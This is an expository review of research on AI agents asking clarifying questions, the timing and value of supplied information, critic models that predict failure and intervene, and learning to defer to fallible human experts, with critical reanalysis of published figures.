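A run without a question keeps its own result, and a run with a question is given the same system's average result with full information. The last column below shows the estimated gain as a share of the success lost relative to the complete version.

| Version of the task | Completion | Success | Estimated success with replies | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
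| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

This design shows how much each kind of gap harms the result, which Ask-F1 can't show because it counts every missed fact equally. An agent without a goal usually fails to finish, and the user can see that. When the constraints are missing, agents finish as often as before, but every finished run breaks a rule. These failures are more dangerous because the work looks complete.

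Agents seem to have rarely asked about constraints, so the tiny gain in the last row doesn't mean that asking is useless. No run succeeded without a question, so the whole gain comes from runs with one. If those runs succeeded at the typical full-information rate of 76.5%, a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of runs. An agent could have asked permission before opening sensitive files, even if it may be unfair to blame it for breaking a rule that nobody told it.

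Counting the value of questions can also change which system looks best. The harness NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete runs, while the other three averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. Its success rate was 2.3 points below Codex's without replies, but 6.4 points above it when the estimated value of replies was included.

Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, so it doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds. The smaller of the two DeepSeek models succeeded at least once in three runs on 39.9% of the incomplete versions, but in all three runs on only 11.0%. A user who runs an agent once may therefore get a failed attempt on a task that pass@3 counts as solved.

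The estimate is also weak because it gives any request for clarification the full-information result. A vague question counts as much as a precise one, and the formula assumes that the reply supplies everything missing. Real replies often don't. In the Ask2Decide study, 43% of people's responses to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. Huang and colleagues also don't account for the user's time, so a system that asked for clarification in every run would reach the full-information ceiling. HiL-Bench checks each question and would penalise such a system for the irrelevant ones.

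## The best moment to ask, measured by supplying the answer

Ask-F1 gives a question the same credit whether the agent asks it at the first step of a task or the last, although an answer may be useless once the work is finished. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how much the timing matters by controlling when the agent got the answer. They disabled its question tool, let it start a task with a fact missing, and then sent it the fact in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the expected trajectory, which is the sequence of tool calls and messages in a run. They compared these runs with the full-information ceiling and with runs in which the agent never got the fact.

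The experiment used 84 incomplete tasks and four models, one of which ran on only one benchmark. Models made three attempts at each task in each of the seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. The score is again pass@3.

### Where the incomplete tasks come from

The tasks are a subset of LHAW, short for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use tools such as databases and search services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro requires repairs to real code. A language model splits each request into pieces of information of four kinds:

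- **Goal:** what to produce.
- **Constraint:** rules and thresholds, such as a date range.
- **Input:** where to find the data.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as what a company's jargon means.

The model also rates how badly the task would go without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The pipeline then deletes pieces that are important and hard to guess.

Agents attempt each shortened task several times. Pu and colleagues call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed but the results vary, and benign if agents reliably fill it in. They discard requests that have become a different valid task. For example, removing the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 turns it into a request for all users, so an agent that lists every user has done nothing wrong.

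They also tested agents that could question a simulated user. On MCP-Atlas, average pass@3 was 96% with the complete request, 44% with the incomplete one, and 73% when the agent could ask. The missing facts were clearly worth having, but this comparison doesn't show at what point in a task they were worth having.

### Value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to agents' questions. Let $b$ be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. If $b_y$ is what the agent would believe after hearing the answer $y$, the value of a question $q$ is

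$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

The agent should ask only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that a report should use fiscal quarters instead of calendar quarters. The right report is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Acting now is worth 6 on average and acting after the answer is worth 10, so the answer is worth 4. When the answer always leads to the right action, its value is the probability of error times the loss from an error, and comparing that value with the cost of asking gives the cost rule again.

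Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities themselves. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. But their formal model allows only two moves, asking another question or committing to a final action, so a late answer has no unfinished work to disrupt.

Gulati and colleagues add the unfinished work. For a missing fact of kind $d$ that arrives at time $t$, they propose the bound

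$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t)\le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1-C_d(t)\bigr),$$

where $C_d(t)$ is the agent's commitment. They define commitment as the share of the actions taken so far that depend on the missing fact. This looks like a slip, because if the very first action depends on the goal, commitment is already 1 and the bound makes the goal worthless from then on. The bound makes more sense if commitment is the share of all the dependent actions in the run that the agent has already taken. If ten actions depend on the goal and the agent has taken three, at most 70% of the original value remains.

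They expected the value of a goal to fall quickly, because the goal affects almost everything the agent does, and the value of an input to fall slowly, because the input affects only the steps that use the data. They didn't measure commitment, so the experiment tests these predictions but not the bound.

The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that this depends on the action. Reading a file changes nothing, and an agent can delete a file it has created. But it can only follow a mistaken email with a correction, and it may be unable to recover a settled payment. If an agent has taken only actions that change nothing or can be undone, it can start again when the missing fact arrives and lose little except time.

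### The timing curves

The table gives pass@3 for three of the four kinds of information. Gulati and colleagues had too few context tasks to support a conclusion.

| Benchmark | Missing fact | Never informed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Informed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
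| MCP-Atlas | Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
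| TheAgentCompany | Constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effect of timing is clearest for goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through the task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, and by 70% the information no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted CSV data for a spreadsheet, but uninformed agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. Agents told at 10% used CSV from the start. When told at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

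Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs keep their value for longer, until about halfway, but the evidence is thin. Agents given an input at either 30% or 50% scored 0.36 on MCP-Atlas, compared with 0.33 for agents that were never informed. That difference is less than one success across the 28 combinations of task and model. A goal supplied at 30% closed a quarter of the gap to the ceiling, while an input supplied then closed about an eighth.

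The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since supplying a goal at 90% raised pass@3 from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can easily rewrite code before anyone tests it. In theory, information can't have negative value, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. So when agents did worse after a late message, as with inputs supplied at 90% on MCP-Atlas, either they handled the message badly or the difference was due to chance.

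The cells are so small that differences between them could well be due to chance. For goals on MCP-Atlas, successes fell from 14 at 10% to 9 at 30%, out of 18 combinations of task and model. In the paper's significance tests, late information helped significantly only for outcome-critical goals and constraints, and only up to 30%. Supplying inputs had no significant benefit at any point.

The published sample sizes also don't match the number of task-model combinations. TheAgentCompany has 30 tasks and three models, which makes 90 combinations, but the results list 130. SWE-Bench Pro should have 54, but the results list 88. The paper says it counts each combination once, under its main kind of missing information, but it probably counted some twice. On MCP-Atlas, about half of the 144 combinations are missing because the analysis drops any combination with an incomplete run.

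Because the models' results correlate, Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing effects come from the tasks rather than from particular models. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany. But the results would also correlate if some tasks were easier than others for all the models. This explanation is more likely here, since TheAgentCompany had the highest correlations and almost no timing effect.

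### Constraints and an oracle gap of zero

On MCP-Atlas, agents scored 0.12 on tasks with a missing constraint, whether they were given the constraint at the start or never learned it. The oracle gap is therefore zero, so the flat curve is not evidence about timing. The same is true of TheAgentCompany, where no agent completed a missing-constraint task under any condition. Only SWE-Bench Pro has a nonzero gap, and the benefit of learning the constraint there fell by about half between 10% and 90% of the way through the task.

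Constraints can matter on MCP-Atlas despite the zero gap there. When Pu and colleagues removed constraints from MCP-Atlas tasks, pass@3 fell from 87–100% to 31–37%, and letting agents ask recovered 29 to 45 percentage points. Three of their five models were also in Gulati and colleagues' experiment. Something in the newer setup evidently made the tasks much harder even for a fully informed agent. Grading may be part of the reason, since Pu and colleagues counted a task as passed if the agent met 75% of its checkpoints.

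### When the models chose for themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the models could ask whenever they liked:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average position of first question | Sessions completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | | |

The paper concludes that no model asks at the best time. However, its best time for goals comes from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal at 10% didn't help at all. By the paper's own account, GPT-5.2's average asking time of 43% is early enough for inputs. The paper also calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every session had something missing, so asking in 52% of them isn't obviously too much.

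The ask rates may not be good evidence about the models either. The models were told that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it. Pu and colleagues gave the same instruction on the same benchmark, and the three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. The 300 sessions covered only seven underlying tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model asks. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy.

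Agents' questions may suffer more from poor formulation than from bad timing. Pu and colleagues had a language model check the runs where agents asked something for faults. It found bad timing in at most 4% of each model's runs, but badly formulated questions in 45% to 97%, often because the agent had bundled several questions. This could help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 despite asking later and less often, though the two models differ in many other ways.

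### Measuring progress by an informed run

The percentages in the timing curves are shares of the average length of the same model's fully informed runs on the task. An uninformed agent's run may be longer or shorter. If the agent explores for twice as long, the message labelled 90% arrives before the run is half over, and if the agent gives up early, the run may end before the message is due.

The percentages are also less precise for short tasks. Informed runs on MCP-Atlas took 6 to 20 actions, and the experiment rounds each percentage down to a whole action, with a minimum of one. The 10% message therefore came after the first action in nearly every task, and in a six-action task the 30% message came at the same point. Some informed runs on SWE-Bench Pro took only one action, so all five messages arrived together, which makes late information look better on that benchmark than it should.

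Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, instead use the uninformed run as the baseline. They record an agent working on an incomplete or mistaken request, replay the run up to a chosen point, and then insert the user's update. On 165 web tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without the update. It succeeded 47% of the time when the update came 20% of the way through the run, and 57% when it came 80% of the way through. For this model, late updates helped at least as much as early ones.

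They report that weaker models do worse as the update comes later. That finding needs checking, because the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 are identical at three of the four points, including the scores on each website, so one set is probably a copying error.

### An answer the agent didn't request

An agent that asks a question has identified that something is missing and expects a reply. In the timing experiment, the fact arrives unannounced, and a model may not trust it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted corrections while models were reasoning about math and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. When it came 30% of the way through the reasoning, the model had doubted the correction in about 80% of the errors. Adding a line, written as if by the model, saying that the correction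 came from the user solved the problem on two easier math sets and reduced it on harder ones.

Those corrections contradicted the original problem and appeared in the middle of the model's own reasoning. Gulati and colleagues' messages looked like ordinary user messages and mostly added a detail, so they probably aroused less suspicion. The paper calls its curves upper bounds on the value of information, but an answer the agent had asked for could still be worth more.

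In another respect the experiment is too generous, because the message tells the agent what information is missing as well as supplying it. An agent working alone has to notice the gap first, which often takes exploration, as the HiL-Bench test without database access showed. On MCP-Atlas, the 10% message usually arrives after a single action, when many gaps can't yet be seen. A reference that an agent could realistically match would supply each fact at the first point where exploration could have revealed that it was missing.

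## When accurate failure prediction makes agents worse

Agents often fail to notice that they need help, so a developer might have a second model monitor them and intervene. A study published in February 2026 tested this with a critic, a small language model trained to predict during a run whether the agent will fail. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest step and let it try again. A warning kept the step and added a message asking the agent to reconsider.

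On recorded runs the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, so it nearly always ranked failures as riskier than successes. The researchers then let it intervene on three benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Each agent attempted every task three times. The table shows rollback with a calibrated critic:

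| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with rollback | Change (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2 | −10 to +6 |
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | −2 | −9 to +6 |
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | −26 | −34 to −18 |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 12.2% | −7 | −17 to +4 |
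| GAIA, 30 tasks | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −7 | −20 to +7 |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30 | −43 to −17 |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% | +1 | −2 to +4 |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0% | 0 | −4 to +4 |

The intervals are calculated from the published success rates. They are rough, because they treat three runs of the same task as independent.

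MiniMax lost 25 to 27 points on HotPotQA in each of the three repeats. The study's abstract gives 26 points as the largest drop, but its tables include larger ones on GAIA, where MiniMax lost 30 points with calibrated rollback and 34 with warnings from an uncalibrated critic.

The best result was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, also with uncalibrated warnings (reported p = 0.014). The study tested Qwen on that benchmark with four main combinations of calibration and intervention. A standard correction for four comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, so this gain narrowly misses the threshold if the reported p-value is uncorrected.

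### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, or ruin one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate when left alone, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes with the intervention, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. The agent succeeds at a rate of $1-p$ alone and $(1-p)(1-d)+pr$ with the intervention. The change is

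$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly alone. The intervention corrected 7 of the 42 failures but made 11 of the 58 correct answers wrong, a net loss of four correct answers. With $r$ at 0.17 and $d$ at 0.19, the intervention would break even at a failure rate of 0.53, above the actual 0.42.

A pilot on ALFWorld had a failure rate of 0.89. The intervention rescued a fraction $r=0.12$ of the failures and ruined a fraction $d=0.56$ of the successes. But failures were about eight times as common as successes, so it rescued $0.89\times0.12=10.7\%$ of all runs and ruined $0.11\times0.56=6.2\%$, for a predicted gain of 4.5 percentage points. The break-even failure rate is 0.82.

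Earlier work on self-correction, where a model reviews its own answers, uses the same accounting. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the chance of keeping a right answer from the chance of fixing a wrong one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that, if those chances stay constant, repeated correction moves accuracy towards $r/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and $d$ is the chance of spoiling a right one. This is the break-even success rate, so a model that starts above it gets worse with each round.

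Self-correction also does the most harm on the questions models already answer best. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, revisions by five models made 342 correct answers wrong and fixed 233 wrong ones. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones.

### Why good predictions were not enough

The rates $r$ and $d$ combine the critic's accuracy with the agent's reaction. To separate them, suppose the critic interrupts a share $h$ of the runs that would fail and a share $f$ of those that would succeed. If an interruption rescues a failing run with probability $r'$ and ruins a successful one with probability $d'$, the change in success is

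$$p\,h\,r'-(1-p)\,f\,d'.$$

AUROC measures only how well the critic can keep $h$ high and $f$ low. It doesn't measure whether interrupting an agent improves its performance, and it doesn't set the threshold for interrupting. The critic interrupted MiniMax an average of 2.7 times per task, even though MiniMax could answer 64% of the HotPotQA questions alone. Calibration reduced GLM's average from 2.5 to 0.7 but barely changed MiniMax's.

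The researchers traced the ruined runs to interruptions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one case, Qwen immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, Qwen started searching, and the critic interrupted the search too. After 18 steps, Qwen ran out of time without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 46% of HotPotQA runs, up from 3%, so forcing it to answer before the step limit might have prevented much of its collapse.

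Changing the critic's threshold didn't solve the problem. Qwen's best score on HotPotQA at any threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 was 54%, compared with 57% alone. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, while the critic itself gave 51%. (The same set-up gave 54.7% in the main runs, so small differences here mean little.)

Allowing interruptions only after step 5 gave a 53% success rate, and the study recommends avoiding early interruptions. This rule can limit the harm on easy tasks, but it can also remove the benefit of interrupting on hard ones. On ALFWorld, using it with rollback reduced Qwen's success rate to 4.3%, below the 5.8% it achieved alone.

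Part of the harm may come from adding any text to the agent's history. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, inserted extra turns into unfinished ALFWorld runs without changing the simulated house or the number of actions left. One failed action with its error message reduced success by 4 to 5 percentage points, and a neutral turn of the same length reduced it by 1 to 2. Agents also correct many mistakes unaided. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors on computer and web tasks, though they didn't always go on to finish the task.

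It is better to predict which runs an intervention would improve than which runs will fail. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) found a large difference between these two targets in a field experiment on reminders to renew student financial aid. It estimated that reminding the students least likely to renew would work considerably worse than reminding the same number of students chosen at random.

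Accurately predicting when an intervention will help adds little if intervening selectively is barely better than always intervening. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, predicted which of an agent's failures would become successes if it could see error messages and retry. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.945. But allowing retries on every task gave 41.6% accuracy, and allowing them only where hindsight showed they helped gave 43.1%. So no predictor of when to allow retries could have gained more than 1.5 percentage points over always allowing them.

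### The oracle that interrupts only failures

The critic study also measured how much a perfect critic would gain. Its oracle intervenes only on runs that would have failed, which makes $h=1$ and $f=0$ and leaves a gain of $p\,r'$. The researchers compared this with running the agent twice and picking the better result with perfect judgement, a small version of the any-correct oracle for routers. On HotPotQA the results were:

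| Agent | Failure rate alone | Points gained by oracle intervention | Points gained by picking the better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 4.0 | 11.0 |

The study's text doesn't always match this table. It puts the gain from oracle intervention at 3–8 points in one place, 4–8 in another and 1–3 in the conclusion, while the table supports 4–8. The text puts the gain from selecting the better of two runs at 11–17 points, but the table shows 7–11. Selection still gains more than intervention for all three agents, by 2–7 points rather than the 6–11 stated in the appendix.

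This difference must come from a low recovery rate, because the oracle never touches a run that would have succeeded. The paper's explanation, a "disruption tax" on intervening in the middle of a run, doesn't fit for the same reason. Interrupting failing runs rescued fewer of them than starting again from scratch would have. Oracle intervention rescued 18% of Qwen's failures, whereas a gain of 11 points from a second run means that Qwen succeeded on 26% of the tasks it had failed the first time. For MiniMax, the figures are 11% and 31%.

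Both oracles use hindsight, and part of a gain from hindsight can be luck. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) picked the best kind of advice for each online shopping task after seeing the results, which raised the score by 9.6 points. The gain fell to 6.5 points when it ran the same choices again.

A plain rerun is therefore a useful control for any claim of recovery. *AgentTether* (2026) includes this control in a test of 123 customer-service tasks that an agent had failed. Up to three reruns without feedback repaired 43% of them. Telling the agent only how its failed run had been judged repaired 39%, and the full system, which diagnosed where the run went wrong and corrected the agent along the way, repaired 69%. All of these methods depend on knowing that the first run failed, and users often don't know that.

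### Warnings and knowledgeable helpers

The critic tells an agent that something may be wrong, but a person or a stronger model can also supply the missing information. In Jin and colleagues' experiment with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a small Qwen model answered 5% correctly. When told to request any facts it didn't recall, it gave far fewer wrong answers, but its accuracy fell to 2%. When Jin and colleagues answered those requests with passages from the sources cited for each question, accuracy rose to 60%.

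That helper was close to ideal, because it had the sources in which the answers could be found. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested a more ordinary one, a stronger model that gives advice while a cheaper model does the work:

| Advice | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| At the first opportunity only | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% |
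| At random moments | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| At every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| At learned moments, up to four times | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |

Randomly timed advice helped even in customer service, where the cheaper model failed only 27.5% of the time on its own. The break-even failure rate for the critic's interruptions of Qwen on HotPotQA was about twice that. The condition $p>d/(r+d)$ applies to any helper, but the critic's low recovery rates don't carry over to one that supplies facts or better reasoning. Timing still matters with a good helper. In software repair, learned timing scored 20 points higher than random timing with only slightly more consultations.

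Agents can also ignore good advice. With learned timing, 58% of the remaining software failures occurred because the cheaper model ignored relevant advice, which was the most common cause. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found similar resistance to feedback from a model with access to nearly complete correct answers.

### What a 50-task pilot can detect

The critic study recommends that developers first run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$, and deploy only if $p$ exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

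When all three rates come from the same tasks, the formula gives exactly the difference in success rate between the two conditions. The pilot is therefore an ordinary comparison of success rates that also reports the losses and gains. Listing them separately is useful when ruining a good result is worse than failing to rescue a bad one.

The pilot's $r$ and $d$ are less reliable for predicting results at a different failure rate. Applied to the agents' failure rates on the full ALFWorld benchmark, they predict gains of 8 points for Qwen and 2 for GLM. The observed gains were 1 to 3 points for Qwen and at most about 1 for GLM. Evidently, $r$ and $d$ differ between agents or sets of tasks.

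Fifty tasks are also too few to confirm a small gain. At the ALFWorld pilot's rates, the intervention would rescue about five tasks and ruin about three. The approximate 95% interval for the gain of 4.5 points runs from −7 to +16, and reliably detecting a gain of that size would take more than 600 tasks. The interval may also be too narrow, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that standard error bars usually understate the uncertainty in small evaluations. A collapse like MiniMax's is much easier to detect, because it would reduce the number of successes by about 13 out of 50 tasks.

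A third condition, in which the agent repeats every task without the intervention, would make $r$ and $d$ easier to interpret. An agent's results vary from run to run, so some failures become successes and some successes become failures even without the intervention. Judging from Qwen's best-of-two results, a second unassisted attempt would appear to rescue 26% of its failures and ruin 19% of its successes. The formula then gives a break-even rate of 0.43, which equals Qwen's failure rate. Unless the paired runs share random choices, much of the measured disruption could be ordinary variation.

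Small pilots work best for choices with large consequences. Jin and colleagues used 20 labelled tasks per benchmark to decide whether to replace a small model with a stronger one. This gave an average score of 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always replacing it and 58.1 for choosing the best option on every benchmark. Using the same kind of pilot to decide whether to allow retries gave a score only 0.2 points higher than always allowing them.

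A 50-task pilot is therefore a reasonable way to block an intervention that does severe harm, but passing it is weak evidence that the intervention helps. The critic study tested its pilot only on more tasks from the same benchmark, so a developer who changes the agent, the helper or the kind of task would need to run a new pilot.

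## Deferring to a fallible expert in breast screening

Handing a case to a person can make the result worse, because the person may be wrong where the system would have been right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for this situation. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right:

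$$P(\text{expert right}\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_y P(y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is everything the model can see about the case, and the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer. If asking carries a penalty, the expert's advantage must also outweigh it, as in Shaikh's threshold for escalating.

A common shortcut is to defer whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed level. The made-up example below has 100 images of each kind and a level of 80%:

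| Kind of image | Model right | Expert right | Defer below 80% confidence | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 93% | act | act |
| Blurred | 70% | 60% | defer | act |
| After surgery | 85% | 95% | act | defer |

The shortcut and the best rule both defer 100 images. The shortcut leads to 58 errors on average, more than the model (48) or the expert (52) makes alone. It sends the expert the blurred images, on which the expert does even worse than the model. The best rule leads to 38 errors. If the model's and the expert's mistakes were independent, a hindsight oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either of them had it would make 13.

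### Learning the rule

To apply the best rule, a system has to estimate when the expert is right, so its training data must include the expert's answers. In the obvious two-stage method, a developer trains the classifier, then trains a second model to predict the expert's accuracy, and the system compares that prediction with the classifier's confidence.

This works if the classifier is flexible enough. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where it fails. An expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the classifier can only draw a straight line. A line fitted to all the cases fits neither group well. The classifier would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

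Their solution is to train both parts together by treating deferral as an extra class. The network outputs a probability $p_y$ for each answer $y$ and a probability $p_\perp$ for deferring. On a case with the correct answer $y$, the training loss is

$$-\log p_y-\mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\log p_\perp .$$

The second term counts only if the expert was right. When the loss is at its minimum, $p_y$ is proportional to the true probability of answer $y$, and $p_\perp$ to the true probability that the expert is right. For a blurred image with two possible answers, the outputs would be 0.44 and 0.19 for the answers and 0.38 for deferring. The system picks the largest output, 0.44, so it answers by itself, as the best rule requires.

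In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) calculate how much two-stage training can lose. For a classifier with VC dimension $d$, there is always some combination of data and expert for which the loss is at least $1/(d+1)$. This lower bound is 10 percentage points for $d=9$ and shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible.

### Exact solutions

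Minimising this training loss gives the best rule only if the network can represent any function. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, study the case where the classifier and the deferral rule must each use a straight boundary. They prove that even when a perfect pair of boundaries exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

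The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only where the classifier outputs "yes" and the deferral rule leaves the case to the classifier. Finding the two boundaries therefore means finding a region enclosed by two straight cuts, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

Hard problems can still be solvable at moderate sizes. Mozannar and colleagues write this one as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which commercial solvers exist. For each training case $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers, $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong, and $e_i$ be 1 if the expert is wrong. The solver minimises

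$$\sum_i(\varphi_i+r_ie_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\quad \varphi_i\ge 0 .$$

$\varphi_i$ equals the classifier's error unless the system defers, in which case $\varphi_i$ can fall to zero and only the expert's error counts. Further constraints tie $r_i$ and $t_i$ to the two boundaries. A hospital could also limit the share of deferred cases or require equal error rates across patient groups.

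The solution is exact only for the training cases. In one simulation with 1,000 training cases, the exact solution had an error rate of 11.2% on new cases, compared with 7.5% for the best possible pair. A faster approximate method that Mozannar and colleagues propose for larger problems had 17.8%, and the best earlier method had 21.4%.

On real data the differences were much smaller. In detecting airspace opacity on chest X-rays, the faster method was right 91.3% of the time and the best alternative 90.8%. Deferring on the model's confidence alone scored higher than the two-stage comparison of confidences on six of the nine realistic tasks, though often by less than a percentage point. These results don't support Mozannar and colleagues' description of the two-stage comparison as the better method, or their advice that developers try it first. The simpler rule ignores the expert's accuracy,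 which may do little harm if that accuracy is hard to estimate from a small number of recorded answers.

### What a handover throws away

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, argue that even the best deferral rule can perform poorly, because the final answer comes from either the model or the expert and never uses what both know. In their example, a model sees one yes-or-no feature of a patient, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and a doctor learns another from the patient's history. Together the two features determine which of four equally common labels is correct:

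| Vital signs | History | Correct label | Model can narrow it to | Doctor can narrow it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | A or B | A or C |
| 0 | 1 | B | A or B | B or D |
| 1 | 0 | C | C or D | A or C |
| 1 | 1 | D | C or D | B or D |

The model and the doctor each have to guess between two labels, so each is right half the time. Every deferral rule based on the vital signs is therefore 50% accurate. If both guess at random, a hindsight oracle that picks the right guess whenever there is one reaches 75%. A system that combines the two features is always right.

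The doctor's guess can be useful even when it is wrong. Suppose the correct label is A and the doctor guesses C. A system that defers to the doctor answers C. But the guess implies that the history feature is 0, and the model already has the vital signs, which are 0, so a system that combined the two would answer A.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose asking the expert for information and passing it to a second model, which makes the final prediction. If the number of requests is limited, the system should ask about the cases where the answer would reduce the expected loss most. In the example, asking about half of the patients would raise accuracy to 75%.

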